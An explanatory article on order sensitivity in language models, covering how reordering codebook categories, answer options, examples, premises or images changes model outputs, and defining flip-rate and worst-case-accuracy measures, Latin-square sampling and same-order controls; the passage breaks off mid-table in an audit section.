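# Order sensitivity in language models: how the sequence of listed items changes outputs, and what pipelines do about it

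## How a language model reads and writes a list

Order sensitivity is a language model's tendency to give a different output when the order of the items in its input changes, even though that order carries no information. A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues; ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. People use these models to sort documents into categories, choose among options and create category systems. In each of these tasks the model receives or produces a list, which must have some order.

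In a case from political science, He, Brandt and colleagues (*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, 2026) gave four openly available models a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and coding rules. Its 15 categories included AGREE, AID, THREATEN, PROTEST and ASSAULT. For each news report, the model had to pick the category that fit what one party did to another. For example, an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces should be coded as PROTEST, but as THREATEN if the activist only announces it.

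The team then reran the same 312 reports with only the order of the codebook entries reversed. On average across the four models, 21.2% of the answers changed, or about 66 reports. With a shorter codebook, 25.5% changed. Accuracy barely changed (61.9% before the reversal, 62.5% after) because the models lost some correct answers and gained about as many. Someone checking only accuracy would have missed the change, but a researcher using the labels as data would have a noticeably different dataset. The four models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and He and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

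### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. In their example, a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of around 100,000 tokens, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the ending "ing" as an example. A category name such as MOBILIZE may be one token or several.

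The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. After "The capital of Germany is", "Berlin" should get the highest probability and "Bonn" a much smaller one. To write text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence starts with the prompt, which is the text the user supplies.

Choosing a category works the same way. Suppose a prompt contains a sentence, lists some topics and asks for the matching topic and nothing else. The model produces a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. If each of the K topic names is a single token, the probability of topic k is

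p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

and the topic with the highest probability is the answer. The scores depend on the whole prompt, including the sequence of the topics, so the answer can change when the topics change places, according to *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026).

### Attention, the causal mask and position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps a string of numbers for each token (its representation) and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the operation that lets one token's representation draw on those of other tokens. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin use for teaching, the new representation of token i is a weighted sum,

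a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, over all j ≤ i

where x_j is the representation of token j and the weight α_ij is larger the more relevant token j is to token i. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the token "it" puts most of its weight on "chicken" and "road".

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and the tokens before it. If a codebook lists THREATEN before PROTEST, the model can use the entry for THREATEN when it processes the entry for PROTEST, but not the reverse. Reversing the list reverses this relation for every pair of entries. The answer comes after the whole list, so the model can use every entry when it writes the answer, but it computed its representation of each entry without using the entries that follow.

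The third ingredient is position information. The model's input encodes each token's place in the sequence, so the network receives a different input for the same word in third place than in thirtieth. *Set-LLM* (2025), which proposes a model that ignores the order of listed items, explains why designers cannot simply remove the mechanisms that make models sensitive to list order. With neither position information nor a causal mask on the input, a model ignores the order of all its input tokens and could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

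### A set turns into a sequence

In mathematics a set has no order, so {Hearts, Clubs, Spades} is the same set as {Hearts, Spades, Clubs}. A prompt can't express this, because the curly brackets are just more tokens and the items between them have to appear one after another. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked models very simple questions about small sets. One question was whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East". Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, answered correctly, but it answered wrongly when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

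Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, put the requirement that such a model breaks into a formula. Take n items and a question, and let q_π be the prompt that presents the items in arrangement π. An order-invariant model would satisfy

P(y | q_π) = P(y | q_π′)

for every possible answer y and any two arrangements π and π′. Ordinary transformers do not guarantee this equality, since moving an item changes both its position information and the tokens that it can attend to.

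When a model writes a list, each item joins the context and influences the items that follow. Models often fall into a customary order, such as January to December for the months. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which a model listed the members of a set, and compares their customary order with the model's internal ranking of candidates for the next item. The correlation was around 0.5 when the list began with the customary first member, and it fell as the starting member came from later in that order. The proposed explanation, a plausible hypothesis, is that training text usually gives such sets in one familiar order.

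The categories in a hierarchy exist side by side, as do the subcategories within each one, but a model has to write them one after another. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) includes a prompt for building a two-level codebook from sample transcripts. Each subcode needs a note on near-miss content that it does not cover, "to separate it from its neighbours". When the model writes this note for the first subcode, it has not yet written the neighbours. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and on Claude Opus 5.5 users cannot turn this off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The model can use this reasoning to draft the neighbours first, but it also writes the draft as a sequence of tokens, so the subcodes in it still have an order.

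### Temperature, and why identical calls can differ

The software still has to choose one token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* works through an example using a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for".

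| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which should produce the same text every time. Models hosted on a company's servers often produce different texts anyway. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

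The cause is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can vary slightly with the order in which the machine adds the terms. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which users cannot see or control. When the lab switched to routines whose additions do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

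Numerical noise of this kind matters most when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, on several types of chip, the effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An item on the border between two categories falls in that middle range.

Users often cannot set the temperature to 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer the setting, and Anthropic's service rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programming site Real Python. At temperature 1, a model that gives one category a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 will give different answers in 48% of pairs of identical calls. A changed answer after a reordering is therefore weak evidence of order sensitivity, so a fair test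 also has to repeat the unchanged prompt. He and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random draws cannot explain their 21.2%, though rounding might account for a few of the changes.

### Pipelines and orders that nobody chose

Software assembles many of the lists that models read, with no person arranging the items. A pipeline is a chain of model calls and ordinary code in which one step's output becomes the next step's input. For example, a pipeline might begin with a codebook prompt like the one above. The first call reads a sample of transcripts and writes the codes, and ordinary code adds a catch-all code for leftovers. In the assignment step, the model places each remaining passage under one of the codes, which are listed in whatever order the first call wrote them.

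Other orders are just as accidental. A database may return rows in the order it stored them. A clustering program, which groups similar texts automatically, gives each group a meaningless number, and the next step may well list the groups by that number. Software also assembles prompts from stored examples, and *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) calls the sequence of such examples "typically arbitrary".

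The effect of an arbitrary list order can be hard to notice when the order never changes. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) tested models on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images with ten types of land to recognize, and always listed the types in the same order, with annual crop first and pasture sixth. A model that favors the first option would seem good at recognizing annual crops. After a correction that removed the effect of position, one model's accuracy on annual crop fell from 55% to 36%, and its accuracy on pasture rose from 30% to 51%.

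A retrieval step searches a collection for passages or candidates that suit a request and returns the best match first, so the order of its results carries information. In a test, a ranked list can reveal too much. In two of the datasets used in *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of how well models locate and identify what is in an image, an image classifier had already ranked the candidate answers by its confidence. The study did not test those lists in their original order, because the ranking would have given the answer away.

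### How fast the orders multiply

A permutation is one ordering of the items. With n items, there are n choices for the first place, n − 1 for the second, and so on, which makes n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 permutations.

| Items | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 15 | 1,307,674,368,000 |

At one call per second, testing one question about ten items in every order would take 42 days. Testing the 15 categories of the political codebook in every order would take more than 41,000 years.

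Hergert and colleagues could test every order because their sets had only four items. Even so, 22 sets, several kinds of question and 2,880 prompt wordings required 8,709,120 queries for each of seven models, about 61 million in total. Studies of longer lists have to sample orders. Chu and colleagues drew 8 random orders for each question, *Seeing Is Locating* used three, and He and colleagues compared the original codebook with one reversed and one shuffled version.

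Samples this small give a fair idea of how a model does on an average order, but they can easily miss a rare bad one. Hergert and colleagues found that on many of their sets, the model failed for a few orders but answered correctly for the rest. If one of a set's 24 orders is bad, a test of eight different orders drawn at random has a one in three chance of including it.

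## When order should matter and when it should not

Before counting bad orders, a tester has to decide what counts as a different answer and whether the difference is a mistake.

### Definitions

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, define the terms for decision models, which read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Let π be one arrangement of the options, and let â(π) be the option with the highest probability under that arrangement. The model is order-invariant on the question if

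â(π) = â(π′) for all arrangements π and π′

Order sensitivity is how much a model's answers or accuracy change when the same items are rearranged. The term applies only when the order carries no information.

Requiring only that the top answer stay the same is weaker than the equality that Chu and colleagues ask for, under which every probability has to stay the same. Suppose a model gives PROTEST a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in another, and gives THREATEN the rest. It picks PROTEST both times, so it meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. The weaker condition is enough for software that stores only the top answer. Software that samples its answers, or that sends every case below 0.8 to a human coder, needs the stronger one.

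Neither condition requires the model to compute the same thing internally for every order, and a model can evidently register the order and still return the same answer. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for G(F(3)). Each problem appeared in the same 50 orders. Models that solved more of these problems also represented the different orders more distinctly internally, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 across three versions of the task. In the hardest version the link was inconclusive after Tao controlled for model size, and a correlation cannot show that encoding the order helps.

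A test of order sensitivity has to compare the items a model chooses, not their labels. If PROTEST moves from option B to option D, a model that answers B and then D has not changed its answer. Likewise, two groupings are the same if they contain the same groups in a different order. A model can be order-invariant and still be wrong, for example if it answers PROTEST to every question.

Position bias is a narrower idea: a general preference for items in certain places. *DIAL* (2026), which deals with models that judge which of two responses is better, expresses it as one number per judge, positive if the judge favors the response shown first and negative if it favors the other. For longer lists, the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) considers a case in which the score of option i in place j is

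c_i + b_j

where c_i depends only on the option and b_j only on the place. A model with unequal values of b has a position bias. A model can also be order-sensitive without one, if the order changes its answers in a different way on each question.

### Randomness and wording

When outputs are sampled, a model is order-invariant in the strong sense if its probabilities are the same in every order, even though two identical calls can give different answers. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) describes an audit of Jev, a commercial decision model, that allows for this variation between identical calls. The audit tests 90 examples in four additional orders each and also sends the unchanged requests two more times.

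Jiang and Zhai (2026) tried to separate the effect of wording from that of order in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask whether one person is in front of another. One version only reshuffled the statements. Another also reworded them, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". Reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording all the statements lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

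The 1.4 points are weaker evidence of order invariance than they seem. The original statements were already in random order, so reshuffling them should leave average accuracy about the same even if many individual answers change. For example, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on prompts that were both reshuffled and partly reworded, but it got exactly one of the two prompts right in 32.9% of the pairs.

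### A general preference or an effect of one question

Suppose a model scores a news report 2.0 for PROTEST and 1.6 for THREATEN before order has any effect, then adds 1.0 to whichever category is listed first. PROTEST wins 3.0 to 1.6 when it is listed first, but THREATEN wins 2.6 to 2.0 when the order is reversed. If the model adds the same 1.0 on every question, subtracting it from the first category's score makes PROTEST win in both orders.

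Now suppose the model adds the 1.0 to the first category on one report and to the second category on the next. Each position gets 0.5 on average, so a correction based on that average adjusts both equally and changes no answers. The model is as order-sensitive as before, but it has no position bias to remove.

The models that Liu and colleagues trained were closer to this second situation. Averaged over seven datasets, the share of questions that their basic model answered correctly under every tested order was 10.4 points below its average accuracy. They also tried two corrections that learn one adjustment per place and apply it to all questions. One left the gap at 10.4 points and the other widened it to 12.5, which the team attributes mainly to effects specific to each question. Their training data spread the correct answers evenly over all places, which would discourage a general preference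 for any place, so these corrections may help more with models trained on less balanced data. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions about several images, where the bias was conditional and subtracting one fixed correction did not remove it.

Asking the same question in several orders can reduce both position bias and the effects of neighboring options, though not equally. Suppose each score has the form c_i + b_j, where c_i depends on the option and b_j on its position. Rotating the list through all its positions then gives every option the same total from the b terms, and the *AnyJev Technical Report* proves that averaging the log probabilities removes the bias exactly. But rotation mostly keeps the same neighbors together. In the four rotations of A, B, C, D, option B comes directly after A in three. If the score for B depends on A coming just before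 it, most of that effect remains after averaging.

### Hard cases

Order should not matter in tasks that only require counting. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models sets of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels was more common. In sentiment analysis, for example, a set might contain 1,100 positive texts and 900 negative ones. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst of seven arrangements, and the gap was about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when the items with the more common label came first.

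Reversing ranked search results without telling the model gives it false information about relevance, so a different answer may be reasonable if the passages disagree. Chu and colleagues accordingly treat retrieved documents as an unordered set when they are unsorted. But if only one passage gives the year a bridge opened, the answer should be the same in any order. The answer should also stay the same when the prompt states that the passages are in no particular order.

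Readers tend to assume that events happened in the order they are described. "She resigned. The board opened an inquiry" suggests a different story from the same sentences reversed, so a model asked why she resigned may rightly change its answer when they are swapped. If the text dates both events, sentence order adds no information about which came first, and an answer that changes with it is an error.

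The order of steps in a proof matters because each step may use only the premises and earlier steps. A model grading a proof can therefore correctly accept the steps in one order and reject them in another. The premises are all assumed from the start, so their order should not affect whether the conclusion follows.

Suppose a prompt includes a list of categories and a note that they are sorted from most to least common. When an item fits two categories equally well, the model has a reason to favor the one higher on the list, because the more common category is the better guess. Without the note, the same preference is a position bias that happens to help with this list and will cause errors when the next one is ordered differently. Printing each category's count next to it solves the problem, because the frequency information no longer depends on the order.

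Order should matter when a question refers to an item's position. If a question asks about "the second image" and the images are swapped, the right answer usually changes too, so an unchanged answer is suspect. Reordering multiple-choice options has the same effect when one of them is "both A and B". An audit has to remove or rewrite these questions before it counts changed answers. A model that ignored order everywhere would fail on them, which is why some designs handle ordered and unordered inputs differently.

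### Premises in a reasoning problem

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) is the best-known evidence on premise order. Models had to prove statements from facts and if-then rules about made-up properties. The order of the rules varied and was measured by τ, which is 1 when the rules follow the order of the proof and −1 when they are exactly reversed. The table gives the share of correct proofs on problems with 12 rules, all needed for the proof.

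| Order of the rules (τ) | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (order of the proof) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them, although the order does not affect whether the conclusion follows. They tended to apply the rules in the order given, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they often invented a fact to make it fit. The same study reordered sentences in 220 school mathematics problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and it had overlooked the order of events in time in 45% of the problems it got wrong only after the reordering.

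All of these models are now old, and models that write out their reasoning first do much better, at least up to a certain length. Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort answered 99.9% of the original prompts correctly and 99.4% of the reshuffled and reworded ones, for lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people and a somewhat different set-up, the figures were 94.0% and 65.0%. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) put misleading evidence either before or after the correct evidence, and reasoning models were generally less affected than others.

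Order still affects reasoning models, though. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested models on whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, and found that the order of the conditions significantly affected performance on every type of problem. On one type, shuffling the conditions improved performance, apparently because related conditions in a row had misled the models.

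The best order also varies by model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of inference, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% correct when the specific premise came before the general one, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse.

### Worked examples in a prompt

Prompts often include a few solved examples to show the model what to do. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used four film reviews labeled positive or negative as examples and tested all 24 orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Larger models were often less sensitive to order, but not on every task. A good order for one model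 could also be bad for another. One order gave 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on one with 0.8 billion.

These results did not settle whether order matters as much as the choice of examples, which had received most of the research attention. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 15 models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters plus GPT-5-nano. For each task, they drew 10 different sets of examples, sorted each set in a standard way, and applied the same 10 rearrangements to every set so that orders were comparable across sets. They measured accuracy on 500 test questions for all 100 combinations. To measure the effect of order, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders of each set and averaged the results. To measure the effect of example choice, they did the same across the sets for each rearrangement.

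Changing the order of the examples moved accuracy by 1.97 percentage points on this measure, and changing the examples themselves moved it by 2.25, only about 14% more. The choice of examples had a 9% larger effect than their order in classification, and a 46% larger effect in tasks such as mathematics where the model writes out an answer. For GPT-5-nano, order had a larger effect than choice (2.34 points against 1.98).

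Two points is much less than the drop from 85% to 50% that Lu and colleagues saw, but the figures are not directly comparable. The two points are a typical deviation, while the drop is the difference between the best and worst orders. Li and colleagues also used newer models and 8 to 28 examples per prompt instead of four. Some combinations of model and dataset still varied a lot. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on DBPedia, a dataset with 14 categories, the deviation across orders was 8.8 points.

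The two studies agree that a good order is hard to reuse. Li and colleagues could find one by trying up to 128 orders on separate development questions, and for classification 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach 98% of the best possible accuracy. But the best order from one mathematics dataset did no better than a random one on another, so good orders are unlikely to convey something useful about the task. Whether a review is positive or negative doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so a label that changes with the order is an error.

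### A usable test

In most of these cases, order should matter only if a careful person who knew the order was arbitrary could justify a different output when the items were reordered. Reordering a set of texts should not change the count of positive and negative ones, but reordering images can change the answer to a question about "the second image", because the question refers to the order.

People also react to order, so the test is what a person could justify, and a model's mistake still counts when a person might make the same one. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reviews research on human reasoning in which people prefer premises in an order that lets them draw a conclusion at each step. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that changing the premise order often stops people from committing a fallacy,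 and finds the same effect in a majority of the models it tests.

By this test, the 21.2% of answers that changed when the political codebook was reversed are hard to defend. A coder could not justify switching from PROTEST to THREATEN just because the entries had traded places. The switch would be justified if the codebook told coders to use the first category that fits, since the order would then be one of the rules.

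Order sensitivity is a little harder to judge when a task has several good answers. Two competent analysts will probably build different category systems from the same transcripts, and so might one analyst on two different days. Each system may be defensible, but the order of the transcripts is no reason to prefer either. A tester can't call either output wrong, but can count the model as order-sensitive if reordering the transcripts changes the system more than rerunning the model on the same order does.

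Sometimes the test reveals a fault in the prompt. If a careful person couldn't answer without asking whether a list is ranked, the prompt should specify whether it is.

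## How order sensitivity is measured

Researchers measure order sensitivity by asking a model the same question with the listed items in several orders, then counting how often the answer changes or how often it is right. The same set of answers can produce very different figures depending on how they are counted.

### Flip rates and accuracy

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and a model answers A, A, B, A, A, A when shown the options in six different orders. Each letter refers to the same option wherever it appears in the list.

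Suppose a model gets the same question with its items in six different orders and answers A five times and B once. Any-flip is 1 if the answer changed at all and 0 if it did not, so here it is 1. The any-flip rate of a test is the share of its questions with an any-flip of 1. The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that gave different answers. Six orders make 15 pairs, and the single B differs from each of the five As, so the pairwise flip rate is 5/15, or 33%.

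Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all orders, here 5/6. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right under every order, here 0. Over a whole test, the share of accuracy retained is worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy. A model that averages 80% and gets 60% of the questions right under every order retains 75%.

| Answers under six orders (A is correct) | Any-flip | Pairwise flip rate | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
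|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A A B A A A | 1 | 5/15 | 5/6 | 0 |
| A A A B B B | 1 | 9/15 | 3/6 | 0 |
| B B B B B B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a model can be perfectly stable and always wrong. A team can compute the flip rates on its own unlabeled data because they don't require an answer key.

For N questions and m orders, let â_n(π) be the answer to question n under order π, let g_n be the correct answer, and let 1(…) be 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The definitions of accuracy and pairwise flips follow Liu and colleagues:

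any-flip rate = (1/N) Σ_n 1(the m answers to question n are not all equal)

pairwise flip rate = (1/N) Σ_n (pairs of orders with different answers) / (m(m − 1)/2)

average accuracy = (1/N) Σ_n (1/m) Σ_π 1(â_n(π) = g_n)

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ_n 1(â_n(π) = g_n for every π)

accuracy retained = worst-case accuracy / average accuracy

Published studies use "flip rate" on its own to mean different things. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, uses it for the pairwise rate. *Maya a1* (2026), which tests a decision model, uses it for the any-flip rate. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* compares the answer under each new order with the answer under one main order. If six orders produce the answers A, A, B, A, A, A, the any-flip rate is 100% and the pairwise rate is 33%. Comparing against a main order gives 20% if the main order is the first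 and 100% if it is the third. With only two orders, as in the reversed political codebook, all three measures give the same number.

### Why the number of orders matters

The any-flip rate can rise but not fall as a tester adds orders, because a new order may bring the first disagreement but cannot undo an earlier one. A question whose answer changes under just one of its 24 orders counts as a flip only if the sample includes that order. The expected pairwise rate stays the same however many orders the tester draws. For this question it is 8.3%, because the odd order is part of 23 of the 276 possible pairs.

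The number of orders tested has a large effect on the any-flip rate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested eight open models on four-option questions under all 24 orders. The average any-flip rate was 37.7% across four of the orders and 47.2% across all 24. The ranking of the results stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.997). Any-flip rates from studies with different numbers of orders are therefore not comparable, but comparisons within one study are fairly safe.

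Worst-case accuracy has the same weakness in reverse, since testing more orders can lower it but never raise it. Liu and colleagues use it as the main measure in their audit of ten decision models, and note that their sampled figures understate the true order sensitivity.

Accuracy also limits the any-flip rate. A question whose answer changes has a wrong answer in at least one of its K orders, so the any-flip rate is at most K × (1 − average accuracy). With four orders and 95% average accuracy, at most 20% of the questions can flip. This limit is part of the reason accurate models look stable. But Ok and colleagues also found a rank correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and flips on four-option tests where accuracy was 75% or lower, which is too low for the limit to have any effect.

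The measured flip rate also depends on the mix of questions. The English-language decision model in *Maya a1* flipped on 19.7% of 605 English questions, but on 36.4% of the questions in other languages, where it was close to guessing.

### Latin squares

A tester who can't afford every order needs a good sample of them. A common choice is a Latin square, a set of n orders of n items in which each item appears exactly once in each position. Here is one for four options:

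| | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Order 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Order 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Order 4 | D | A | B | C |

Rotating a list of four options takes 4 calls per question, instead of the 24 needed to test every order, and a list of 60 options takes 60 calls. Each option appears once in each position, so an uneven answer key or an unrepresentative random sample of orders can't be mistaken for position bias.

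When a test uses only one order, a model can appear sensitive to order even when it isn't. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) gives an example. GPT-4.1 mini scored each option without seeing the others, so their order could not affect its answers, but its accuracy was only 77.4% on questions whose correct answer was D. Options such as "all of the above" usually come last and make little sense in isolation. When Hanna and Feng removed questions with such options, accuracy on the remaining D questions rose to 82.6%.

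The square above is cyclic (each order moves the previous order's first item to the end), so most items keep the same neighbors. Ok and colleagues found that switching to a different balanced set of four orders changed the answer to about 10% of the questions whose answers were stable across the cyclic orders. *Bits or permutations?* reduces the problem by adding the four rotations of the reversed list, for a total of eight orders. Liu and colleagues draw a random Latin square for each question.

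### Where the changed answers land

A flip rate does not measure whether the changed answers favor certain places. Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions under each of the four orders in the table, for a total of 40 answers. On each of eight questions, it picks the same option under every order. That option appears once in each place, so these 32 answers split evenly, eight to each place. On the other two questions, it always picks the first option listed, which adds eight answers to first place. First place gets 16 of the 40 answers (40%), and each other place gets 8 (20%).

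The standard deviation of those four shares is 8.7 percentage points, and only the two flipping questions contribute to it. Ok and colleagues prove that under balanced orders

spread of all answers over places = any-flip rate × positional skew

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of the same shares among the flipping questions alone. Here the any-flip rate is 20%, the flipping answers put 100% on first place and 0% elsewhere, and the skew is 43.3 points. A model that flipped on half the questions with a skew of 17.3 points would have the same 8.7-point spread. Reporting only the spread would hide that the second model changes its answers two and a half times as often.

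A related measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer. When Hanna and Feng had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reason before answering, this deviation dropped from 5.6 points to 0.8 on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. The any-flip rate hardly changed, going from 54.7% to 53.3%. The model had lost most of its general bias toward certain positions, but more than half of its answers still depended on the order.

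### The same-order control

Sampling alone can produce a very high any-flip rate. If an order-invariant model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two categories, six calls will all agree only about 5% of the time, so its any-flip rate will be about 95%.

The remedy is a same-order control. The tester sends one unchanged prompt as many times as there are orders in the main test, computes the any-flip rate of the repeats, and subtracts:

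order effect = any-flip rate (different orders) − any-flip rate (same order)

The result can be negative. If order has no effect, both rates estimate the same quantity, and either can come out higher by chance. With 100 questions and a true rate of 95%, differences of 3 points in either direction are common.

The difference can also be negative when order does matter, if the model is unusually uncertain under the repeated order. Suppose a model gives two categories equal probability under the original order but gives the same one 95% under each of the five other orders. Repeating the original order six times would produce a flip on 97% of such questions, while using each of the six orders once would produce a flip on only 61%. The difference is −36 points, even though the model is clearly order-sensitive. Repeating several orders, not just the original, guards against this.

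The two rates being subtracted also need to come from the same number of calls, because the any-flip rate rises with every call. Ok and colleagues therefore compared two calls under the same order with two calls under different orders when they tested three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions.

| Model | Any-flip rate, four orders | Two calls, same order | Two calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
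| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The first column combines the effect of reordering with ordinary variation between calls, and the other columns suggest that this variation accounts for most of GPT-5.6 Terra's 11.6%. GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which the gap between the last two columns was too large to be likely by chance. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was slightly negative.

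Models that return probabilities allow a finer comparison. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0.3 between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* reports that reordering the options given to the decision model Jev moved its probabilities by an average distance of 0.168, 0.062 and 0.069 on three datasets, while repeating the same request moved them by 0.042, 0.017 and 0.016, about a quarter as much.

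### Facet-Probe

Facet-Probe, a Stanford audit from June 2026, applies the any-flip rate well beyond multiple-choice options. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models that accept both text and images. Twelve were open models and six were commercial models, including Gemini-Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5. The audit ran more than 400,000 trials on 12 datasets of 70 to 200 questions each. Each question appeared in six random orders, the same six for every model. If a question had fewer than six possible orders, some were repeated.

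| What changes places | Average flip rate, 18 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 9% | 79% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% | 72% |
| Ranked search results | 26% | 8% | 41% |
| Images | 24% | 10% | 58% |
| Mixed text and images | 50% | 24% | 84% |

No model was order-invariant. Gemini-Pro 3.1 did best, averaging 13.4% over the five kinds, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, did worst with 62%.

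Two of the rows depend on scoring decisions. For the images, Paruchuri and colleagues removed 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset and 5 of the 200 in the other because they referred to an image by its position. In the mixed row, most answers are whole paragraphs, and 81–99% of the answer sets differed in wording, so another model judged whether the six answers in each set meant the same thing. On a dataset with short answers, this method produced 5 to 11 points more flips than directly comparing each answer with the correct one. The 50% may therefore be somewhat too high.

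More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 across the 18 tested. Paruchuri and colleagues treat this only as a description of their sample. Several models belong to the same families, and the researchers estimated capability from the same trials that produced the flip rates. The arithmetic limit on accurate models' flip rates also contributes to the correlation. Size had diminishing returns in the open InternVL3.5 family, where the flip rate fell from 42% at 4 billion parameters to 38% at 14 billion and was 39% at 38 billion.

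The audit ran its same-order control on only two models, Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3, at temperature 0. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the order effect was roughly 51–75% of the flip rate. The table gives the results on two sets of medical questions.

| Items reordered | Model | Six calls, same order | Six different orders | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
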